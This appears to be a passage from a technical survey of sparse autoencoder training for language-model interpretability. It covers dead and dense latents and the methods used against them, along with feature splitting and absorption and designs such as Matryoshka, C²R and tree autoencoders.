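A dead latent is an empty column in the activity table, and a latent that fires on nearly every token is an almost full column. L1, TopK and BatchTopK all permit both. As shown earlier, average L0 is the sum of the latents' firing frequencies. No frequency can exceed 1, so a rule that only fixes average L0 at k can be satisfied with as few as k live latents. With 8,192 latents and k = 64, up to 99.2% of the dictionary could be dead.

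A cap on firing frequency rules out latents that almost always fire, but it does little to prevent dead ones. With 8,192 latents and an average L0 of 64, a cap of 10% of tokens requires only 640 latents to be alive, so up to 92.2% can be dead. Requiring every latent to fire on at least a share f of tokens does rule out dead latents, but it also forces the average L0 to be at least M × f, where M is the number of latents.

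A dictionary that uses all its latents can usually reconstruct better, so the reconstruction error favors keeping latents alive. But gradient descent often can't revive a dead latent.

### How latents die

Let e be a latent's row in the encoder, d its column in the decoder, z its value, and r = x − x̂ the reconstruction error on one input. The squared error has these slopes:

slope for e = −2(d·r)x if the latent is active, and 0 if it isn't

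slope for d = −2zr

When a latent doesn't fire, z and both slopes are zero. A latent that never fires therefore gets no correction, even if it could be useful.

When a latent stops firing, other latents take over its role. Suppose the French latent stops firing early in training. The error on French texts then contains the French direction, and training reduces this error by adjusting the latents that are active on those texts. For example, a cooking latent may shift towards the French direction because it fires on French recipes. As the other latents reduce the error, less of it remains for the French latent to correct if it ever fires again.

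*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) reports that large learning rates or strong sparsity penalties can make latents stop firing altogether during training. Latents that rarely fire are at particular risk because they get few corrections. With 4,096 tokens in a batch, a latent that fires on one token in 10 million gets a correction about once every 2,400 steps. Ayonrinde describes a cycle in which latents that fire often come to fire even more. This cycle can also run in reverse, with a latent firing less and less until it stops.

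### Death rates in the original papers

The most frequently cited death rates come from very different experiments.

| Source | Rule | Model | Latents | Countermeasures | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | L1 | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 million | Transposed initialization, gradual L1 | 2% |
| Templeton and colleagues | L1 | Claude 3 Sonnet | 4 million | The same | 35% |
| Templeton and colleagues | L1 | Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | The same | 65% |
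| Gao and colleagues | TopK | GPT-2 small | 2 million | None | Up to 90% |
| Gao and colleagues | TopK | GPT-4 | 16 million | Transposed initialization, auxiliary loss | 7% |
| Ayonrinde | Feature Choice | GPT-2 small | About 6,000 | A quota for each latent | 0% |

Ayonrinde reports that 64.7% of the latents in the largest Claude dictionary are dead, but Templeton and colleagues say only "roughly" 65%. The extra digit probably comes from Gao and colleagues, who mention 12 million live latents out of 34 million. Both numbers are rounded, and they leave 22 million dead latents, or 64.7%. Ayonrinde's table also lists this dictionary as using resampling, but Templeton and colleagues refer to a recipe that Conerly and colleagues published in April 2024, which doesn't use it.

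Ayonrinde attributes the 90% figure to the autoencoder with 16 million latents, but Gao and colleagues measured it on GPT-2 small with 2 million latents and k = 32. The language model and the dictionary size both changed between the 90% and 7% measurements, so the drop is not a before-and-after comparison.

Ayonrinde's table also lists 0% dead latents for Feature Choice at 16 and 34 million latents. The experiments described in the paper only cover dictionaries of up to 24,576 latents, 32 times GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions. The larger figures are also hard to reconcile with the stated batch size of 1,536 tokens. If each of 34 million latents fires at least once per batch, the average token has at least about 22,000 active latents. An average L0 of 300 would need batches of about 112,000 tokens. Ayonrinde mentions larger batches but gives no details of runs at this scale.

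The 0% dead latents at about 6,000 latents is more credible, but a quota for each latent guarantees that result while it is in force. In the same table, TopK also has no dead latents at this width, compared with 9.0% and 5.1% for two L1 designs, so the quota isn't necessary to prevent them here.

The number of latents counted as dead also depends on how long a latent must go without firing. Templeton and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both use a threshold of 10 million tokens, while *SynthSAEBench* uses a million samples. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses training steps, 100 for GPT-2 and 1,000 for the language model Mistral. If a faithful latent represents a feature that occurs independently on one token in a million, the chance that it doesn't fire in 10 million tokens is about 0.005%. For a million tokens the chance is 37%, so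 a short window can make many faithful latents look dead.

Two comparisons are still informative. Templeton and colleagues used the same model, layer and penalty strength for all three dictionaries, and the death rate rose from 2% to 65% as the dictionary grew. Gao and colleagues gave their L1, Gated and ProLU baselines countermeasures too, and the death rates were similarly low, which suggests that the choice among these rules has little effect on how many latents die when countermeasures are in place.

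### Bringing latents back

Bricken and colleagues used resampling, which interrupts training to give dead latents a fresh start:

1. Find the latents that have been silent for a long time.
2. Find directions in which the dictionary reconstructs the activations badly.
3. Reset the weights of the dead latents to point in those directions, and resume training.

Gao and colleagues resampled dead latents in their GPT-2 baselines four times during training. A resampled latent isn't necessarily faithful, because the error on one input can mix several missing features that further training has to separate.

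Another countermeasure is to initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, as Conerly et al. and Gao et al. do, so that each latent's encoder row and decoder column point in the same direction. Neither group derives why this helps, but the slopes above suggest a reason. Early in training, while the reconstruction is still small, r is close to x. If e and d point in the same direction and the latent is active, d·r is then positive, so the reconstruction error pushes the latent's value up. If e and d point in unrelated random directions, d·r is negative about half the time, and training pushes the latent's value towards zero on those inputs.

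Conerly and colleagues also raise the L1 coefficient gradually from zero over the first 5% of training, which gives latents time to become useful before the penalty reaches full strength. They report that under 1% of latents were dead with this recipe and that it worked without problems up to several million latents. But Templeton and colleagues found that 35% of latents were dead in a 4-million-latent autoencoder trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, so the recipe doesn't keep dead latents rare in every model.

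The auxiliary loss, called AuxK, corrects dead latents continuously. For each input, Gao and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Reconstruct the activation as usual with the k selected latents, and compute the error r.
2. Among the latents that have been silent for 10 million tokens, take those with the largest readings, typically 512 of them.
3. Use these dead latents alone to build a reconstruction r̂ of the error.
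4. Add ‖r − r̂‖², multiplied by a small coefficient such as 1/32, to the loss.

The auxiliary term, AuxK, gives dead latents a gradient even though the main reconstruction still leaves them out. They are trained to reconstruct what the live latents miss, and they enter the top k once their activations are large enough. AuxK adds about 10% to the computation. In tests on GPT-2 small with 2 million latents, AuxK and the transposed initialization accounted for most of the reduction in dead latents. With either or both, the number of dead latents spiked early and then generally fell.

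TopK is a population rule that limits how many latents fire on each token. AuxK adds a lifetime condition, based on how long each latent has gone without firing. Gao and colleagues say that this makes one firing in 10 million tokens in some sense the minimum frequency, though a weak auxiliary loss doesn't strictly enforce it. Resampling imposes a similar condition at intervals.

Ayonrinde's extra loss term for dying latents extends AuxK to latents that still fire, but less often than the Zipf curve predicts. It replaces AuxK's very low minimum firing rate with one that depends on the expected frequency. The quotas in Feature Choice go further, since even the lowest, one firing per batch of 1,536 tokens, is about 6,500 times AuxK's minimum.

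### Latents that start out dead

Simon and colleagues found cases in which the auxiliary loss barely helped. They trained TopK autoencoders with the same settings on many kinds of models. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, but 72% died on AlphaFold3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the structures of proteins and other biological molecules. In ESM3, a protein language model, death rates ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the layer.

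The cause was a large constant part in the activations. If μ is the average activation, and the encoder offsets start at zero, a latent's reading is

e·x = e·μ + e·(x − μ)

The first term is the same for every input, and only the second depends on the input's content. Suppose one dimension always has a value near 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent with a weight of 0.01 on the large dimension gets about +10 from it on every input, so its reading is always positive, while a latent with a weight of −0.01 gets about −10, so its reading is never positive. The two latents differ only in a small weight that was set at random before training.

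Simon and colleagues measure the problem by γ, the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For random encoder directions and roughly Gaussian variation, they derive the share of latents whose reading is negative on all of N inputs:

share = Φ(−C/γ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and C is about 4.26 for N = 100,000. The share is about 20% at γ = 5. It approaches 50% as γ grows, because half of all random directions point away from the mean.

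TopK makes the problem worse, because a latent also has to exceed nearly all the others on at least one input. The share of latents that never fire is then approximately Φ(t − C/γ), where t is the value that a normal variable exceeds with probability k/M. With M = 8,192 latents and k = 64, t is about 2.42, so at γ = 5 about 94% of latents never reach the top k. As γ grows, the share approaches 99.2%, the limit from the count above. In that limit, the same 64 latents are in the top k on every input, as in the full-column table but at a larger scale.

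Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ's rank correlation with the initial death rate was 0.82 for latents that never have a positive reading and 0.89 for those that never reach the top k. However, the first formula doesn't depend on the number of latents, so a large mean alone can't explain why the death rate on Claude 3 Sonnet rose from 2% to 65% as the dictionary grew.

Some of these latents recover during training. In synthetic data with γ = 20, latents that had positive readings but were dead because other latents had larger ones recovered within about 200,000 steps, as those larger readings shrank. Latents with permanently negative readings recovered only as the autoencoder's offset, which it subtracts from every input, slowly approached the mean input. When Simon and colleagues froze that offset, these latents stayed dead. At γ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of all latents were still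 dead after 2 million steps.

This explains why AuxK fails in the worst cases. It applies ReLU to the dead latents, so a latent with a negative pre-activation gets no correction. AuxK mainly prevents more latents from falling below zero while the winners shrink. The version in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* has no ReLU in its formula, so it could in principle correct latents with negative pre-activations.

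The same detail limits the prediction about minimum firing rates. A rule that applies ReLU first or keeps only positive values, as MinFire and the winner-take-all autoencoder do, can't make a latent fire if its reading is always negative. Feature Choice, taken literally, would keep the least negative readings and so force the latent to fire. This follows from the formulas but remains a prediction, because Simon and colleagues' experiments cover only TopK, ReLU and JumpReLU.

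They fix this by initializing the offset to the average activation or to the geometric median, a kind of average that extreme values affect less. This removes the constant term. Without any auxiliary loss, the share of latents dead at the start fell from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. Gao and colleagues had already initialized their offset this way, following Bricken and colleagues, but others had dropped the step.

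With centered activations, 73% of latents were still dead at the start of training on Evo1, a model of DNA sequences. Four of the 4,096 principal components of its activations contained 99% of the variance, so only latents aligned with those four could fire. Rescaling the activations to have equal variance along every component reduced the share of dead latents to zero.

### Dense latents

A large mean can produce dense latents as well as dead ones, because latents aligned with the mean fire on every input. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) describes a similar outcome in early experiments with L1, where a small set of latents fired on every example and the rest of the dictionary went largely unused. The paper used TopK instead and doesn't test whether the mean was responsible.

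TopK also produces dense latents, particularly when k is large. On GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, Gao and colleagues found many dense latents starting around k = 256, and especially at k = 512. With k this large, an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well by learning the directions of greatest variance and using them on nearly every input, much like PCA. At k = 512, ablating a latent also had less specific effects on the model's output, which suggests these latents were less faithful.

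Other dense latents seem to represent something real. In Gao and colleagues' GPT-2 autoencoders, the two densest latents were always the position latents that TopK seemed to cut off at low values. They fired on about 40% and 35% of tokens. The third densest had its largest value at the first token, but also fired weakly on many later tokens in ways nobody could interpret. It fired on about 30% of tokens in total, a figure that combines a very specific response with what is probably interference.

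*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* tests whether dense latents come from training or from the activations. It takes an autoencoder trained on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removes the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trains a new autoencoder on what is left. The new autoencoder learns far fewer dense latents. Removing an equally large subspace spanned by non-dense latents doesn't have this effect. The results are similar with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training doesn't reduce the number of dense latents.

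This is good evidence that something in the activations causes dense latents. It doesn't show that each dense latent matches a feature, because removing a large constant offset or a few high-variance directions would have the same result. The paper finds that one pair of latents mostly reconstructs the first principal component, though few others align with the leading components.

Dense latents often come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens had such a partner. Latent activations can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies in both directions along a line. If the quantity is above its midpoint on half of all tokens and below it on the other half, each latent can fire on up to half of the tokens. For these quantities, whether the feature is "present" has no clear answer, and the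 definition of a faithful latent fits them poorly.

The paper sorts some of the dense latents into six groups:

- Position latents track the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text.
- Context-binding latents seem to track whichever topic is current, so their meaning changes from text to text.
- Nullspace latents lie in directions with little direct effect on the next word, and some of them affect how confident the model's prediction is.
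- Alphabet latents make the model more or less likely to produce words that begin with a certain letter.
- Meaningful-word latents respond to nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs rather than words such as "the".
- PCA latents reconstruct the first principal component.

The evidence for nullspace latents is partly causal. Removing one pair's direction from the activations changed the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of its uncertainty. Freezing the scaling factor in the model's final normalization made this change much smaller, so the model apparently uses the direction to adjust that scaling.

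Context-binding latents are a more difficult case because no fixed description would fit them, even if the model uses their directions. Steering along a latent's direction moved the model's output towards the topic that the latent had tracked in the given text. An AI judge found 2% to 5% of these outputs unclear when it compared them with examples from the same text, but 53% to 80% unclear when it compared them with examples from other texts.

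The paper explains fewer than half of the dense latents and acknowledges that some may be noisy mixtures of sparse features. Even dense latents that span the right subspace may point in the wrong directions within it. If two signed quantities are present on every token, any two different axes in their plane can reconstruct them, using one latent for each end of each axis. L0 is 2 whichever axes are chosen, so counting active latents can't identify the correct ones.

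These results count against penalties that remove all dense latents, since a model may need some information, such as position in the text, on every token.

### Alive but not faithful

Keeping latents alive doesn't guarantee that they represent the right features. On ESM3, Simon and colleagues also tried normalizing each activation instead of centering it. Dead latents fell from about 75% to about 20%, but the autoencoder recovered fewer known biological concepts.

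Centering improved recovery. A centered autoencoder with 2,048 latents had a latent for 100 of 187 biological concepts, while an uncentered one with 8,192 latents had 73. At the 75% death rate reported for that layer, the larger dictionary would also have about 2,048 live latents, so the gain probably came from better latents, not just more live ones. On synthetic data with γ = 40, the average similarity between true features and their closest latents was 0.97 with centering and 0.38 without.

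A latent can also fire often enough to meet a low minimum and still be almost useless. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, no latents were dead, but more than half fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare latents had the same encoder direction, and attempts to interpret it failed. On one input, 95% of the rare latents fired together. This resembles the full-row table, where each latent has high lifetime sparsity but all of them respond to the same input.

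The same direction appeared in runs with different random starting points, which the author took as a sign that it was real. In its Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic later gave another explanation for a similar cluster in its own autoencoders. Those autoencoders subtracted an offset before encoding, which left a constant value in some entries of the encoder's input. Whenever training pushed a latent down, it lowered the latent's own offset and also changed the latent's encoder weights so that those constants pushed it down further. Latents that training repeatedly pushed down therefore ended up with similar encoder weights, even without a shared feature in the language model.

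In synthetic data, *SynthSAEBench* similarly found that BatchTopK autoencoders with an L0 of 15 had more dead latents than those with a higher L0, despite an auxiliary loss. Many of these latents still fired, but too rarely for the test to count them as alive. The paper interprets this as a sign that training had settled into a poor solution.

Regular firing and good evaluation scores aren't enough to show that an autoencoder's features are faithful. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues kept autoencoders' directions close to their random starting points during training. These autoencoders still scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

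## Feature splitting and feature absorption

A dictionary with no dead latents can still divide a concept among its latents in an unhelpful way. Bricken and colleagues (2023) first described feature splitting, in which a concept that has one latent in a small dictionary often has several in a larger one, each for a narrower version of the concept. Much of the extra room in a large dictionary seems to go into splitting. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Leask and colleagues that when a dictionary doubled in size, only a third of the larger dictionary's latents represented new concepts. The rest covered much the same concepts as the smaller dictionary, but more sparsely.

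### Counting the latents that share a concept

Chanin and colleagues measured splitting on the first letters of words, which a computer can check. For each letter, they did the following:

1. Train a probe on all the latents, with an L1 penalty on its weights, and rank the latents by weight.
2. Train a new probe on the top latent alone, then on the top two, and so on up to 15.
3. Count an added latent as part of a split if it raises the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03.

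In the Gemma Scope dictionary with separate latents for capital L and lower-case l, adding the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each later one added less than 0.01. For the letter N, one latent accounted for nearly all of the F1 score. Chanin and colleagues chose the cutoff of 0.03 by inspecting such curves, and they think any value between 0.01 and 0.05 would work.

Across Gemma Scope's dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B, letter features split more often when L0, the average number of active latents per token, was lower. This is probably because a word starting with a capital L activates two latents if the letter and the capitalization have separate latents, but only one if a single latent represents "capital L".

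Uniform frequency targets should also split common features, because they limit each latent to a small share of tokens. Nobody seems to have tested this, and Ayonrinde's experiments with uniform quotas didn't measure splitting.

### A parent feature and a child feature

Two features form a hierarchy if one of them, the child, is never present without the other, the parent. For example, "is the word *short*" is a child of "starts with S". Suppose the child's direction c and the parent's direction p are orthogonal unit vectors, and each feature has strength 1 whenever it is present. The parent is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%. Then 20% of inputs contain the parent alone, 5% contain both, and 75% contain neither.

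A faithful dictionary has one latent along p and another along c. An absorbed dictionary keeps the latent along p but replaces the other with one along (p + c)/√2. When both features are present, this second latent has activation √2, which gives p + c exactly, and the latent along p is inactive. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly.

| | Faithful | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents when both features are present | 2 | 1 |
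| L1 when both features are present | 2 | 1.41 |
| Average L0 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Average L1 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Firing frequency of the parent's latent | 25% | 20% |
| Firing frequency of the child's latent | 5% | 5% |

An L1 penalty therefore favors absorption. Chanin and colleagues prove this for a whole range of dictionaries between the two. Let δ be the share of the parent that the child's latent has absorbed. When both features are present, the parent's latent fires at 1 − δ, and the child's latent supplies c + δp. Their proof leaves the length of the decoder columns free, so L1 on these inputs is 2 − δ and falls from 2 to 1. With columns of length one, it is

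1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

which falls from 2 to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and to 1.41 at δ = 1. It falls fastest at the start, so gradient descent can slide from the faithful dictionary into the absorbed one.

An L0 penalty has the same two endpoints but doesn't slope between them. It falls only when the parent's latent drops below its threshold, because both latents are active until then. Methods that approximate L0 lie between L0 and L1. For example, p-annealing ends training with a power of 0.2, which makes the slope at δ = 0 a fifth of the slope under L1. This suggests that training should be less likely to reach absorption with a penalty that counts active latents than with L1, even though an absorbed dictionary still has the lower penalty.

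TopK with k = 2 gains nothing from absorption here, because the faithful dictionary fits within the limit. With k = 1, the faithful dictionary has to drop a feature whenever both are present, while the dictionary with absorption loses nothing. Real inputs contain many more features, and when they fill all k places, absorption frees a place for another feature. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives absorption as the optimal solution under both L1 and TopK. Its argument for TopK counts the place that absorption saves as a benefit, so it holds only where another feature can use that place.

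The argument also assumes that the child's latent can match any ratio of the parent's and child's strengths. A latent with a fixed direction can match only one ratio, so when the ratio varies, absorption is partial or leaves some error.

For BatchTopK, the budget is an average over inputs. The faithful dictionary uses 0.30 active latents per input and the absorbed one uses 0.25, so absorption helps only if the budget is below 0.30. Chanin and colleagues tested BatchTopK on a larger toy problem with 12 features. The parent was present on 40% of inputs, the child on 60% of those, and each of the other ten features on 15% of all inputs. A faithful dictionary uses 0.40 + 0.24 + 1.50 = 2.14 active latents per input, and an absorbed one uses 1.90. Only the absorbed dictionary fits within k = 2, and training with that k produced clear absorption. Setting k = 3 would remove this incentive, although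 a budget above the true L0 can cause other problems.

Requiring the parent's latent to fire exactly 25% of the time would rule out full absorption. If the target were instead 20%, its frequency in the absorbed dictionary, the faithful dictionary would be ruled out. A ceiling on firing frequency doesn't prevent absorption, because absorption makes the parent's latent fire less.

Even the correct frequency target does not rule out absorption, because it counts how often a latent fires and ignores how strongly. At δ = 0.99, the parent's latent still fires on 25% of inputs, but its activation is only 0.01 when the child is present. If the frequency target is the only sparsity rule, it neither rewards nor penalizes this solution. Nobody seems to have measured absorption under a frequency target, so this too remains a prediction.

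If several children together cover every case of the parent, absorption turns into splitting. Suppose five children each occur on 5% of inputs, never two at once, and together account for all of the parent's 25%. Absorption then cuts average L0 from 0.50 to 0.25, and the parent's latent never fires, which leaves only the five narrow latents.

### When features only partly overlap

The frequencies in the two-feature example come from Chanin and colleagues' main toy model, which has two more features, each present on 5% of inputs. The four feature directions are at right angles in a 50-dimensional space. Chanin and colleagues trained an L1 autoencoder with four latents on 100 million inputs. When all four features occurred independently, each latent matched one feature. When the child occurred only with the parent, the parent's latent stopped firing on inputs that contained the child, and the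 child's latent pointed along the sum of the parent and child directions. The other two latents were unaffected.

Absorption was only partial when the hierarchy was weaker, with 5% of the child feature's appearances coming without the parent. The parent's latent fired at 0.67 on an input with both features, compared with 1.00 on an input with only the parent. Full absorption would have caused errors on inputs with only the child.

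Varying the parent's strength also led to partial absorption. On inputs where the child had strength 1, the child's latent fired at about 1.27. The parent's latent fired at 0.22 when the parent's strength was 1, at 0.12 when it was 0.90, and not at all when it was 0.75. These numbers are consistent with the child's latent always supplying about 0.78 of the parent's direction and the parent's latent adding the rest. Checking only whether the parent's latent is above zero would miss much of this absorption, because the latent still fires very weakly on most of these inputs.

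### The latent that misses "short"

The best-known case of feature absorption in a language model is a latent that detects words beginning with S but doesn't fire on "short". Its F1 as a detector of S words is 0.81. Another latent fires on "short", "SHORT" and similar forms. Both latents belong to a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3, which has about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59.

The "short" latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction of a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main S latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as the main latent does on other S words, so it contributes a similar amount along the probe's direction.

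Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model uses this contribution by giving it a few words with their first letters and asking for the first letter of another word. They measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the wrong letters. For "short", ablating the "short" latent lowered this difference by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect close to 0.5. The large effect disappeared when they removed the S direction from the "short" latent and repeated the ablation, so the model had been using the S part of that latent to identify the first letter.

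They turned this test into an absorption rate:

1. Use the splitting measure to find the main latents for a letter.
2. Find words whose first letter the probe identifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fire.
3. Estimate how much ablating each active latent would change the model's answer.
4. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.
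5. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

This measure is conservative because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents share the parent's direction. It also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because after that the model has moved the spelling information to the end of the prompt, where it produces its answer.

The absorption rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in those with a lower L0. All the Gemma Scope autoencoders use JumpReLU, so Chanin and colleagues also trained L1 autoencoders on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK autoencoders on the Llama model. They found absorption in these too. They trained too few autoencoders to rank the methods, but the results show that absorption isn't specific to L1.

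Raising L0 reduces absorption but increases false alarms. At low L0, the first-letter latents had few false alarms but missed many words, and they missed fewer at high L0. None of the dictionaries matched the probes, but average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and about 50 to 100 in the second half. Rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0, so no single value suited every letter.

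### Absorption under different training methods

The broadest comparison comes from Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark that applies eight tests to more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. Its absorption score includes partial absorption and doesn't need ablation, so it works at every layer. For each word, it adds up how much of the probe's direction comes from the main latents and how much comes from other latents. The score is

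absorption = other / (other + main)

If the main latents contribute 1 unit of "starts with S" and other latents contribute 3, the score for that word is 0.75. The score is zero if the main latents account for the full amount in the activation. The benchmark averages these scores over all the words the probe classifies correctly.

The published settings count every latent that makes a positive contribution, however small. A latent that overlaps with the probe's direction by chance therefore adds to the score, and negative contributions don't offset it. This probably inflates the scores somewhat. But this inflation doesn't easily explain why the scores fall as L0 rises, because more active latents should produce more chance overlaps.

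On Gemma-2-2B, with about 65,000 latents, nested Matryoshka autoencoders had the least absorption over the usual range of L0, and L1 autoencoders had the most. TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated and p-annealed autoencoders fell in between, and p-annealed autoencoders consistently had less absorption than Gated ones.

Bussmann and colleagues report scores of 0.49 for BatchTopK and 0.05 for Matryoshka at an L0 of 40. BatchTopK used an average of three latents for each first letter, while Matryoshka used one.

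The positions of L1, Gated and p-annealing fit the prediction about slopes, since Gated autoencoders also train their gates with an L1 penalty. This is only weak support, because the designs differ in other ways and p-annealing also begins with an L1 penalty. Comparing BatchTopK with Matryoshka is more informative because both use the same sparsity rule. Matryoshka changes how the dictionary has to reconstruct the activations, which cut absorption by about 90% at the same average L0.

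Larger dictionaries had more absorption under every method, though the increase for Matryoshka was small. Karvonen and colleagues found the same trend in Gemma Scope dictionaries of up to a million latents. Automated interpretability scores improved with size, so individual latents became easier to describe even as absorption got worse.

Bussmann and colleagues give an example from a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names. With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had latents of their own.

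### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka autoencoders train several nested dictionaries. Bussmann and colleagues used 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B. The first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct the activation by themselves, as did the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and the full set. The training loss is the sum of the five reconstruction errors and the usual auxiliary term for dead latents. BatchTopK still selects which latents are active.

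In the two-feature example, suppose an inner dictionary contains only the parent's latent, and the full dictionary contains both latents. When both features are present, a faithful inner dictionary reconstructs p and misses c, for a squared error of 1. In the absorbed version, the parent's latent is inactive, so the inner dictionary reconstructs neither and the error is 2. Averaged over all inputs, absorption raises the inner dictionary's error from 0.05 to 0.10.

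Nesting prevents absorption only if this added error exceeds the error that absorption avoids in the full dictionary. With a BatchTopK budget of 0.25, the faithful dictionary has to drop one active latent on 5% of inputs, which adds 0.05 to the full dictionary's error. Absorption adds as much error as it avoids if one inner dictionary contains the parent's latent but not the child's, and more if several do. If both latents are in the smallest dictionary, nesting doesn't prevent absorption, because every reconstruction can use both.

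Nesting can also cause feature hedging. A small inner dictionary has no room for most features, and its latents can mix in the directions of those it lacks. In the example, a single latent trained alone without offsets would tilt about 13 degrees from the parent's direction towards the child's.

Matryoshka autoencoders recovered features well on synthetic data. Bussmann and colleagues built a tree of 20 features in which a child feature could appear only when its parent did. They trained an ordinary L1 autoencoder and a Matryoshka version, each with 20 latents. In the ordinary autoencoder, the latents for parent features stopped firing when child features were present. In the Matryoshka autoencoder, they kept firing, and the latents' directions matched the true features with small errors. The researchers set the Matryoshka autoencoder's average L0 to the true value, which is unknown for a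 language model.

In the Gemma experiment with an L0 of 40, Matryoshka explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train. Some loss of reconstruction accuracy is expected, because absorption uses a limited number of active latents efficiently.

### Penalizing redundant columns

Jin and colleagues instead add a penalty that compares latents across a batch. They call the method cross-sample consistency regularization, or C²R. For each latent, it finds the other latent whose decoder direction is most similar and computes

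cos² · (‖zᵢ‖ + ‖zⱼ‖)

Here cos is the cosine similarity of the two directions, with negative values set to zero, and ‖zᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of latent i's squared values over the batch. The penalty is zero for directions at right angles, so it has little effect on unrelated latents.

The norms alone don't always discourage absorption. In the two-feature example, their sum divided by the square root of the batch size is 0.72 for the faithful dictionary and 0.76 for the fully absorbed one, but only 0.71 when the child's latent absorbs a third of the parent. The cosine factor corrects this, making the complete penalty 0 for the faithful dictionary, 0.07 at one-third absorption and 0.38 at full absorption.

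Jin and colleagues' proof applies to the norms without the cosine factor, and it guarantees a pull towards the faithful solution only when absorption exceeds a threshold, which is one-third in this example. In their trained autoencoders, 88.1% of 4,555 absorbed pairs met this condition.

Like frequency penalties, C²R acts on columns of the activity table, but it can have the opposite effect on splitting. Suppose a latent that fires at strength 1 on 25% of inputs splits into five latents with the same direction, each firing on 5%. The total L0 and L1 stay the same. The sum of the column norms rises from 0.50 to 1.12, so C²R penalizes the split. The sum of squared firing frequencies falls from 0.0625 to 0.0125, so the squared term in Smith and colleagues' frequency penalty rewards it.

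Jin and colleagues compared four methods on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents, k = 100 and five training runs each. One method, OrtSAE, directly penalizes similar decoder directions. The last column measures how well replacing the activation with its reconstruction preserves the model's predictions, where 1 means no change.

| Method | Absorption | Latents per letter | Preserved predictions |
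|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 1.10 | 0.9621 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 1.06 | 0.9615 |
| BatchTopK with C²R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 1.04 | 0.9628 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 1.07 | 0.9597 |

C²R cut BatchTopK's absorption by about two-thirds without making its predictions worse. Matryoshka's absorption score is lower than C²R's, although one passage in the paper describes C²R's as the best. The difference between C²R and OrtSAE is smaller than the variation between runs, so the more elaborate penalty may add little to the simple one. All four methods used close to one latent per letter, so there was little splitting to reduce.

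BatchTopK's absorption score is also much lower here than the 0.49 that Bussmann and colleagues found at an L0 of 40. Both experiments used the same model, layer and dictionary size, but different training text. The gap fits the wider finding that absorption falls as L0 rises.

When Jin and colleagues removed the cosine factor or applied the penalty to every pair of latents, absorption fell further but reconstruction became much worse, so some similar latents seem to be useful. The penalty doesn't distinguish between latents that are similar because one has absorbed part of the other and latents that are similar because the network's own features overlap.

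### A tree of latents

Another design, *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat et al., 2026), builds the hierarchy into the dictionary by assigning latents to parents and letting a child latent fire only if its parent does. This makes full absorption impossible if the child has the right parent. In the two-feature example, silencing the parent's latent would also silence the child's, so the dictionary would reconstruct nothing when both features were present.

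The gate alone doesn't prevent partial absorption, since the parent could fire very weakly and still let the child fire. To discourage this, the training loss also penalizes the error in reconstructing the activation from each level of the tree together with the levels above it, much like Matryoshka's nested losses.

Cao and colleagues trained trees of two and four levels on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with 24,576 latents and an L0 between 32 and 80. The trees had less splitting and absorption than TopK and about as little as Matryoshka, and they reconstructed activations better than either. Matching Pursuit reconstructed them best but had more splitting and absorption than TopK.

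A latent can rarely fire if its parent rarely fires. To reduce the number of dead latents, training periodically moves them to parents with more reconstruction error to share among their children. In a four-level tree with an L0 of 32, about 8% of the latents at one level were dead without this step and almost none with it. Cao and colleagues still list a high number of dead latents among the method's limitations and suggest a softer gate.

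They also found that two latents can fire together without being related. A latent for times, such as "today" and "morning", fired weakly wherever another latent fired on words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". Judged by co-activation alone, the politics latent would count as a child of the time latent. In their stricter test, they train a probe to detect when the child latent fires, then require both latents' directions to be among the five in the dictionary most similar to the probe's.

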